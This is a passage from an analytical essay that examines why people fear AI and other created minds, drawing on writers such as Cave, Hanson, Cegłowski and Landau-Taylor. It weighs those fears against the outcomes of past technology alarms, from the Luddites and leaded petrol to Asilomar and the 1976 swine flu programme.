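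This reading of the paperclips is ingenious, but tales of unstoppable production are much older than modern capitalism. In a second-century tale by Lucian, an enchanted pestle would not stop fetching water, and in a seventeenth-century tale, Elijah's golem grew without limit. Blix and Glimmer also expect people's experience of this pressure to depend on their position. An executive may feel the drive for profit as his own wish, while a researcher who could lose her job for discussing risks feels it as a threat. Nobody seems to have tested this with a survey. Even if they are right about where the fear comes from, their account also gives a reason to be afraid, because a company that is afraid to stop is a poor supervisor of a dangerous machine.

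The economist Robin Hanson argued in essays published in 2023 that people fear their descendants, and that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future in general. Later generations have always held values their ancestors would have disliked, and Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, since humans make them and they learn from human culture. There is evidence that people take a gloomy view of moral change. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported in *Nature* in 2023 that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining, and had believed it for at least 70 years.

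Victor Frankenstein's dread of the "race of devils" that his creatures might produce and Butler's vision of machines as our successors are both fears of descendants. But Hanson's explanation fits the fear that machines will disagree with us better than the fear that they will kill us, because even parents who would accept a child's change of religion would object to being killed by that child.

### Rank and position

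Most of the people who have written warnings about created minds were intellectuals, partly because intellectuals write more of everything. In the golem tradition, scholars were calmer than storytellers. Mystics treated the golem as a harmless religious exercise, and storytellers later turned it into a servant that could crush its master. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts.

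Cave (2020) thinks intellectuals have a special reason to fear superintelligence. *The Problem with Intelligence* traces the link between intelligence and power back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings, and to his pupil Aristotle, who held that a man who lacks reason is a slave by nature. European colonisers later used the same argument to justify conquest. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, believed the poor were poor because they were less intelligent. American psychologists then took a French test for finding children who needed extra teaching and used it to rank adults. They gave such tests to 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and one psychologist used the results to rank races.

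Cave argues that people who have learned that superior intelligence gives a right to rule will expect a more intelligent machine to rule over humans. The loudest voices in the debate have been affluent white men. Their privileges rested for centuries on a claim to superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose. He suggests that people outside this elite might be less concerned, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

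Pew's figures seem to contradict that prediction, but they also cover worries about jobs and privacy, so a fair test would need a survey about superintelligence alone. A greater difficulty is that Arthur Samuel, Floridi and LeCun had much the same standing as Wiener, Bostrom and Hinton but came to the opposite conclusion, and a cause common to both sides cannot explain why they disagree. Fear of being outranked also doesn't fit Canning, who was alarmed by an imagined being with a man's strength and a child's intellect.

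Cave is more convincing about which victims get attention. He notes that commentators worry about what AI will do to lawyers and journalists, although much research suggests that people who are already marginalised will suffer most.

Harper suggests a broader version of the same idea, that extinction panics are "elite panics", which influential people create when social change threatens their privileges. This may describe Churchill, who had lost his seat in Parliament, but Wells and Haldane were socialists who wanted society to change, and the executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 were quickly gaining wealth and influence. To establish that threatened privilege causes such panics, Harper would have to show that elites who are losing their position raise more alarms than elites who are gaining influence, and he doesn't attempt this.

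He also thinks certainty of disaster brings "a perverse comfort", because people who believe nothing can be done have no duty to act. That may be true of some pessimists, but it isn't true of Nishimura, who spent years building his robot, or of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

### Arguments that persuade clever people

In a 2016 talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that clever people are vulnerable to this fear because they enjoy following an argument wherever it leads, and the argument for superintelligence reaches an extraordinary conclusion by steps that each look reasonable. He recommends also looking at such a belief from outside. For example, if people in robes and beads invite you to live on their remote compound, you are right to be wary even if you can't refute what they say.

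A long argument can be weaker than any of its steps. If five independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent. People are bad at allowing for this, as AI researchers' inconsistent answers about catastrophe showed in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If a company needs five independent safeguards to work, and each is 80 per cent reliable, the chance that all five work is also about 33 per cent.

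Cegłowski's theory implies that clever sceptics should be persuaded after enough exposure to the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 debate came close to testing this, and it hardly changed the views of the superforecasters, who had shown they were clever in their other forecasts. The argument may persuade certain kinds of clever people, such as those who already enjoy abstract speculation, but then Cegłowski would need to describe them more fully.

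In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about the writers around Yudkowsky. He considers their work brilliant but cut off from real AI systems, and compares it to medieval theology. He admits, though, that by pushing abstract reasoning to its limits they clarified questions of control, which later helped more practical work on safety.

Cegłowski's outside view, judging a belief by who holds it, is a sensible rule for anyone too busy to study a subject, but its result changes as different people take up the belief. In 2016 he could point to a small group of enthusiasts with odd habits. By 2026 the people giving warnings included Nobel laureates and more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories. Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who wondered, before the first atomic bomb test, whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, a worry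 he considered legitimate. It was as abstract and extreme as any fear about AI, and the physicists dealt with it by calculating that the fire could not spread.

### Doom and salvation

The religious scholar Robert Geraci argued in 2008 that popular books about AI repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. His examples were Moravec and Kurzweil, who looked forward to leaving the body behind and living in a paradise of intelligent machines. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to the pessimists and sets out six stages: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials follows, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and the survivors enter utopia. In the AI version, the researcher who succeeds in giving the machine human values takes the place of the saviour.

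The closest resemblance comes from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but not helped to build it. Some readers were badly distressed, and Yudkowsky banned the topic. The anthropologist Beth Singler has compared this idea, known as Roko's Basilisk, to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly doubting him is infinite. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without any. Many had therefore grown up around the older story, though the same is true of most people.

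Religious patterns explain the tone of some writing about AI, and they explain hope at least as well as fear. They fit Kurzweil better than Wiener, who offered no paradise, or Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes no survivors. Thelot's stages are also loose enough to fit a real emergency. The example of a modern rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and an astronomer who accurately warned of one would closely resemble Thelot's prophet.

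### Power and profit

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in Cork, mainly blames self-interest. He argues that a company that warns of a godlike machine presents itself as humanity's guardian, justifies enormous investment and draws attention away from present harms, such as software that times warehouse workers' movements and bathroom breaks. Since the mid-twentieth century, experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks this forecast persists because the date is near enough to attract money but far enough away to delay accountability. He adds that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, have paid for research on the danger and helped place people who believe in it in government.

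His main example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and large numbers of employees threatened to leave. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of superintelligence serves power but "is set aside when it clashes with the interests of capital and control".

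If that is right, the profit motive explains silence as well as alarm, and anyone who uses it to dismiss a company's warnings should be just as suspicious when the company says all is well. The profit motive also doesn't explain warnings from people who had nothing to sell. Wiener owned no computer company, and Hinton left a well-paid job at Google before giving his warning.

### From scholars' possibility to public prophecy

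Ben Landau-Taylor is less interested in why one person becomes frightened than in how a fear spreads. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, written in 2026, he finds the same course in most popular fears that technology would end civilisation:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it reached its greatest conceivable extreme. Their logic is usually sound, given their assumptions, and the public takes no notice.
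2. Some of them argue in public, with vivid details and looser reasoning, that the disaster could happen within a decade or two. The more careful ones still state their assumptions.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario and leave out the qualifications.
4. People wait for twenty or thirty years and then lose interest, mostly without anyone refuting the argument or announcing that the danger is over.

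Landau-Taylor thinks the fear of AI entered public life with the chatbots of 2022. In his view, the idea that superhuman machines would be dangerous was already common, and Yudkowsky and his allies lent authority to the claim that such machines were coming soon. In 2025 "AI 2027," a widely read scenario, had to add a note for readers who took its title as a prediction of doom that year. According to the note, 2027 had been the contributors' single most likely date for human-level AI, and their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

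The account is useful because it separates the people who make an argument from the people who repeat it. It is weaker on why some fears spread and others don't. In the 1860s British intellectuals knew that coal would eventually run out and that industrial civilisation might collapse as a result, but the public never worried much. Landau-Taylor suggests that fears fail to spread partly when they don't match a belief that industrial civilisation will perish through its own hubris, the old idea of Nemesis. Yet he counts "gray goo" among the failures, and the fear of tiny machines consuming their inventors matches that belief at least as well as the fear of AI does. A simpler explanation may be that the fear of AI spread further because anyone can talk to a chatbot, while nobody has ever seen a molecular assembler.

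His last stage has exceptions too. The fear of new weapons that followed the First World War did not fade from boredom after twenty years, because the Second World War began. Landau-Taylor replies, fairly, that civilisation survived and that bullets and shells did most of the killing, but the public was right to expect a catastrophe. The alarm about computers in the early 1960s faded in about ten years, when the machines fell short of expectations.

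If this fear follows the usual course, people will lose interest in the danger of AI between about 2042 and 2052. The psychologist Amy Orben has described a similar cycle in worries about new media. By Landau-Taylor's account, people stop worrying without learning anything new about the argument, so their loss of interest would not show that they were safe. He says that each prediction of doom must be judged separately on its merits.

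### Whether the alarms follow the machines

A simpler explanation for the waves of fear may be that machines improve in bursts and people notice. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined 30 years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009, and that worries about losing control of it, its ethics and its effect on work had grown in recent years. During the same period, computers became much better at recognising speech and images.

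Coverage in the study was also more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, which counts against the idea that newspapers present AI mainly as a threat. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education rose along with the fears. We should expect both to rise if people respond to what machines can do, because a more capable machine can do more good and more harm. But Musk, Hawking and Gates gave their famous warnings in 2014 and 2015, so some of the growing worry in the newspaper may be reporting on the alarm itself. Fast and Horvitz counted what journalists wrote, so their results cannot separate such reporting from a response to more capable machines.

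Coverage has kept growing since then, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in recent years. The tone may also have darkened. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that Sanguinetti and Palomo found news outlets often present AI as frightening, opaque and beyond human control. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a reporter can be hopeful about medicine and, in the same article, describe the machine as if it acted alone.

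The 1920s are the hardest case for this explanation. Nobody knew how to begin building a thinking machine, yet audiences from Prague to Tokyo watched robots wipe out humanity on stage. Progress in AI cannot have caused that, but other technology had changed quickly. Factories had assembly lines, armies had used poison gas, and thousands of men had come home with artificial limbs. People were reacting to these advances, and Čapek's play focused their attention on robots. A burst of progress can apparently cause alarm without determining what people will fear.

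Advances don't always cause alarm. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Both impressed specialists, but neither led to anything like the open letters of 2023, which came after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. Alarm seems to depend more on what people can see for themselves than on what engineers have achieved. Allowing for that, fear of created minds has risen and fallen roughly in step with the machines' progress since about 1960, so the fear probably has something to do with the machines.

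### The genetic fallacy

Even if one of the psychological or social explanations is entirely right, it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is safe. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, treating the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are a poor way to learn chemistry, but other chemists confirmed by better methods that benzene does have a ring.

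Thelot commits the fallacy openly, inferring from AI doom's likeness to older prophecies that policymakers can give today's warnings less weight. Thelot also treats the warnings mainly as a symptom of buried ancient fears. But they could be correct even if the resemblance were perfect. Harper draws a similar comparison with the 1920s but avoids this mistake.

The origin of a belief matters when people have to take someone's word for it. Nobody can check how Paul Christiano arrived at his estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, so it is fair to ask what might have biased him. Wiener warned that a machine may do what people ask instead of what they want. His motives are irrelevant to whether he was right, because anyone can examine his reasoning or test it on a computer. Explaining why people are afraid can therefore make their estimates less credible without affecting the strength of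 their arguments.

The same motives can also make people too calm. A company that profits from AI has a reason to play down its dangers. Google forced out two of its AI researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute that began with a paper on the risks of large language models, although the company maintained that Gebru had resigned. Stories can mislead this way too, since someone who has seen *The Terminator* may dismiss a serious argument because it sounds like the film. People project kindness onto machines as readily as malice. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

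Even the fear of being outranked can lead to denial. In 1950 Turing listed objections to the idea of a thinking machine. One was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we had better hope that machines cannot think. He expected this to appeal especially to intellectuals, because "they value the power of thinking more highly than others". Cave also traces the alarm to this pride in thinking. Turing thought the objection too insubstantial to refute and suggested that the people who held it needed consolation, which is what Seneca had offered Lucilius.

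## How other alarms about technology turned out

The outcomes of similar fears may help us judge whether people are right to fear created minds, though explaining why they do cannot settle the question. People have raised alarms about looms, radios, food additives and bombs, and enough time has passed to judge most of those alarms.

### Machines and work

Economists have worried about machinery since the Industrial Revolution. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace three worries: that machines will take people's jobs, that they will degrade life, and that progress will run out. The worry about progress has been the least accurate. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that scientists had already discovered the more important laws of physics. Albert Einstein published his special theory of relativity two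 years later.

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, had believed that machinery in any trade benefited everyone, but in 1821 he wrote that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He reasoned that employers pay wages out of a limited fund of capital. A manufacturer who has £20,000 and spends £5,000 on a machine has only £15,000 left for wages, so some of his workers may lose their jobs even if the machine raises output. Ricardo thought this would happen only in special circumstances. In the long run, he expected higher output to lead to more saving and so to more demand for labour.

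Some writers acknowledged the danger but still wanted the machines. In 1765 William Mildmay conceded that machinery might "destroy the necessity of labour", but recommended it because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Politicians who oppose limits on AI now make much the same argument.

The Luddites, who broke machines in the English textile districts between 1811 and 1816, were less opposed to machinery than their reputation suggests. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers were mostly angry about low wages and working practices, according to Mokyr and colleagues. In Lancashire, machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool croppers of Yorkshire clearly set out to slow mechanisation.

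Mass unemployment did not follow the introduction of machines in the early nineteenth century. Working-class leaders of the time complained about long hours in the mills, which suggests that people still had plenty of work. The machines could take over only a few human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also developed entirely new products that economists had not foreseen, such as the telegraph, so a handloom weaver's child might become a telegraph operator.

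After 1815, however, factories quickly destroyed the trade of the handloom weavers and frame knitters, who worked at home or in small workshops. Their real incomes fell while factory wages rose. Weavers who feared for their livelihoods in 1815 were therefore right, and the telegraph came a generation too late to help them. Workers in general also waited a long time for the benefits. On one estimate, wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent higher than in the 1780s, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

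The fear of unemployment returned in the 1930s, when the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing people faster than industry could reabsorb them. It faded again after the Depression. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader who predicted that, within thirty years, 2 per cent of the world's workforce might be enough to produce all the goods people wanted. In 2025, thirty years later, farming alone still employed about a quarter of the world's workers.

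People who feared that machines would degrade life had a better case. Adam Smith, who admired the division of labour, thought that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations generally became "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". An 1837 parliamentary report described machines that stripped workers' skin and muscle to the bone. Factory owners used fines and locked gates to make people keep regular hours. Conditions later improved, partly because reformers were alarmed enough to demand laws. From 1833, Factory Acts limited children's hours and introduced mill inspections.

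Some of the working conditions in these complaints now seem desirable. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth observe that people once hated the rigid factory day, while today's pessimists lament the uncertainty of gig work. They take this as a sign that workers can adapt. It could equally mean that people object to having any new way of working imposed on them.

### Radio, jazz and leaded petrol

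Fears about new media come and go faster. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared many of the children's habits to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study and others like it to describe a cycle of four stages:

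1. People start to worry about a new technology, usually one that takes up children's time, and blame it for some wider change in society.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which brings them attention, and hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. The scientists begin almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies.
4. Before they reach useful conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

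In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to juvenile delinquency, and legislators restricted them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed television, video games and YouTube. Carol Tilley, who later examined Wertham's papers, found that he had altered and overstated his evidence.

Orben thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she doesn't conclude that all such fears are groundless. She complains that researchers take so long to investigate a worry that people have usually moved on before anyone knows whether it was justified. She also cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society usually depends on it too much to change it easily.

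The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on data and AI, finds the history more comforting. Its 2023 report by Grady and Castro, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describes a "tech panic cycle" with stages called trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. The examples include 1920s newspapers that blamed jazz for suicides and a murder, and a physician who blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro thought generative AI (programs that produce text, images and music) was entering the most volatile stage, so they advised governments to delay new rules aimed at it until the hysteria died down.

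Much of what people said about jazz was ridiculous, and a government that banned it would have looked foolish. But the fear of recorded music was partly justified. Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and lifted the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro present this as the end of a panic, but the musicians had found a real problem and got some compensation.

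A more serious weakness is that people also stop worrying about things that are harming them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 collection of case studies, includes the history of leaded petrol. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would probably damage people's health. Companies went ahead anyway, and for decades the industry produced nearly all the research on the subject. Drivers got used to the fuel, and its dangers largely dropped out of public discussion.

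In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people had hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the Industrial Revolution. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly once governments began removing lead from petrol. In 1950, leaded petrol would have been in the last stage of the tech panic cycle, "moving on", but that calm would have been poor evidence of whether the experts of 1925 were right.

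### Gene splicing

The first people to worry about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, were those who understood it best. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, she was already uneasy that such work might lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack worried more immediately that the bacteria might escape and carry the virus's genes into people.

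*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risk, recounts that Berg's group joined the two kinds of DNA in 1972. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg held off after Pollack objected. There was no evidence that such a bacterium would make anyone ill, but nobody had made one before.

In 1974 Berg and other scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments they considered most dangerous, which used the DNA of animal tumour viruses or might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany.

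In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and 18 reporters. The meeting was contentious and gruelling, according to the magazine The Scientist. The participants agreed that research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules.

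The NIH then tested the fear directly. In a laboratory built for the most dangerous germs, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours, into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. If Pollack's worry was right, the bacteria should have passed the virus on to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected when the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA. Some other forms of the spliced DNA did infect mice, though far less readily than the virus itself.

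Testing one virus in one strain of bacteria could not prove that all such work was safe. But other researchers found that the laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut, and in December 1978 the NIH began to relax its rules. For some time it revised them about every three months. Congress considered extending the rules to private industry but never did.

The fear of laboratory accidents with recombinant DNA was probably groundless or at least much exaggerated. Supporters of the precautions might say that they worked, but the NIH later loosened the rules while the number of experiments grew enormously. If the rules had been holding back a serious danger, accidents should have become common, yet as far as anyone knows, none has harmed public health. Checking the fear also delayed research only briefly. Scientists lost some months of work and followed strict rules for a few years, and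 in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by spliced bacteria.

The outcome was worse where people intended harm. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Former members of the secret Soviet weapons programme later said its scientists had used genetic engineering to make anthrax and plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the dangers Berg's group had named in 1974.

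### The burning atmosphere and the arms race

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb had checked an even more extreme fear. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at extremely high temperatures two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

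Hans Bethe soon worked out that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument fully in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy the fusing nuclei would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the release exceeded the loss, and even on assumptions that favoured ignition, the loss was greater at every temperature they considered. They still thought the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, and they recommended further work. Governments have since exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it.

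Calculations of this kind can go wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and the explosion was two and a half times as large. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere deserves more trust because it left a margin for error and later tests agreed with it, but the physicists at the first nuclear test could rely only on the margin.

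The danger from the atomic bomb depended on what governments would do with it, which no calculation could settle. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that using the bomb against Japan would start an arms race. An arms race did follow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

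The nuclear war that Churchill and Haldane in effect foresaw in the 1920s has not happened. This may be because each side feared retaliation, because governments made agreements, or because of luck. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was an error. Nine countries still have a total of about 12,000 warheads. Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years.

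### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Examples like these can support almost any conclusion, depending on who chooses them. Hansen and Tickner tried to be more systematic in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as needless scares or excessive regulation, and checked each against the scientific evidence. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later research had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the risk didn't exist.

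| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected blight to devastate the crop again, but the damage was much smaller. From 1977 saccharin carried a cancer warning because it caused bladder tumours in rats, though scientists later concluded that it did not affect humans in the same way. Regulators were also slow to let food producers kill germs with radiation, despite evidence that the food was safe to eat.

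The remaining case, an alarm over swine flu, was the most expensive. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of the virus, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and according to popular theories about flu cycles, a major epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. A member of the advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic appeared, but the committee never properly discussed this.

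Officials suspended the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it seemed to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths, though the vaccine may not have caused all of them. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still don't think President Ford's decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems fair to Ford, but storing the vaccine would have been a cheaper way to prepare.

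Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people ignored, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because they took most of their 88 cases from a few authors who thought regulators did too much. The study can show that those authors chose many bad examples, but not how often alarms in general are false, since nobody has a complete list of alarms to sample from.

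The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no regulator acted on it. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article for Cambridge Network that no campaign could count as a false alarm until it had led regulators to act. The group also wrongly claimed that Hansen and Tickner consider the vaccine question open, when they accept that large studies found no link with autism.

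Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed the count of real risks in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which first reported the results. He objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements. The published list gives his complaint some support, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, among the real risks.

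The 32 uncertain cases matter more to the total. Some have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. If all 32 proved groundless, along with the 11 in which no regulator acted, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88 cases, or just over half. That assumption is extreme, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. But the share of false alarms depends heavily on how people classify the uncertain cases. Still, 28 real risks is a remarkable number to find on lists of scares.

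### Alarms that people acted on

Some alarms led people to remove or reduce the danger. The alarm over nitrites in bacon is a small example. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they could form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators still allowed nitrites, but in 1978 they required producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Two critics of regulation later listed the episode among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

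A much larger case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs. The amount in the air later began to fall, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Scientists measured each of these changes, so the evidence that the Montreal Protocol worked is stronger than the evidence that the Geneva Protocol kept poison gas off Europe's battlefields.

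| Outcome | Alarms |
|---|---|
| False | Lasting mass unemployment from the machines of the Industrial Revolution; the 1976 swine flu epidemic; saccharin as a cause of human cancer; ignition of the atmosphere; probably epidemics from gene-splicing accidents |
| Partly true | Ruin of workers by machinery; degradation of work in factories; loss of musicians' jobs to recordings |
| True | Poisoning by leaded petrol; a nuclear arms race |
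| Averted or reduced by action | Destruction of the ozone layer; nitrosamines in bacon |

Nuclear war fits in none of these rows because the danger is still there. Where several other entries belong depends on how broadly people state the fear. In 1815, the same person might have predicted correctly that machines would ruin the handloom weavers and wrongly that they would leave most people without work.

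## What past false alarms can and cannot show about AI

Sceptics often argue that the present fear of AI won't come true because earlier fears did not. That conclusion doesn't follow, but past alarms can still help us estimate how likely the present one is to come true. An insurer who knows nothing about how a particular eighteen-year-old drives sets the premium by how often eighteen-year-olds in general crash. Someone who knows little about AI can likewise start with the base rate, which is how often alarms about new technology have come true. If 5 in 100 have, then 5 per cent is a sensible first estimate for the next one.

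This version doesn't require anyone to show that the arguments about AI are bad. People who raised false alarms usually had arguments too, and some sounded good at the time. Cold Button Issues' blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* tries to answer Ryan Briggs, who pointed out that people have often predicted that superior beings, usually gods, would end the world, and as far as anyone knows have always been wrong. Anyone who puts the danger of AI well above the base rate therefore has to say what makes AI different.

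But a base rate is only a start. The insurer will raise the young man's premium after his second crash, and she also has to decide which group he belongs to, since eighteen-year-olds with sports cars crash more often. Sceptics and believers can likewise each choose the group of past alarms that gives the answer they want. Alarms about technology in general include leaded petrol and the ozone layer, where the danger was real. Alarms about created minds have almost no outcomes to count, because until recently nobody had built anything that could act against its makers.

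### Coffee and halibut

Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears of coffee, according to the blogger algon33. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said he had repeatedly tried and failed to find a sensible version of an argument of this kind. As it stood, he thought it was no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly believed halibut were not fish.

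One mistaken fear shows only that mistaken fears exist, which everybody already knew. A long list would show more, but only if whoever compiled it was not looking for mistakes. Alexander gives the example of someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker set out to find points in Russia's favour, listeners learn only that Russia is ahead in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects, which they could have guessed. The tanks would be slightly stronger evidence if the speaker had come across them by chance.

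Alexander also lists dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argues that before sceptics can draw a rule of thumb from failed alarms, they would have to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible.

That comparison mixes warnings that proved true with dangers nobody foresaw. The chance that an alarm is true depends on how many alarms have proved true and how many false, so the count should include leaded petrol, which experts had warned about, but not unforeseen dangers. Those are still a good reason to look harder for dangers.

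Alexander finds the same fault on his own side, in Stuart Russell's story of Rutherford dismissing atomic energy, which he had once admired. The story shows only that an expert was once wrong to call something impossible, and experts have also been right to do so, for example about perpetual motion.

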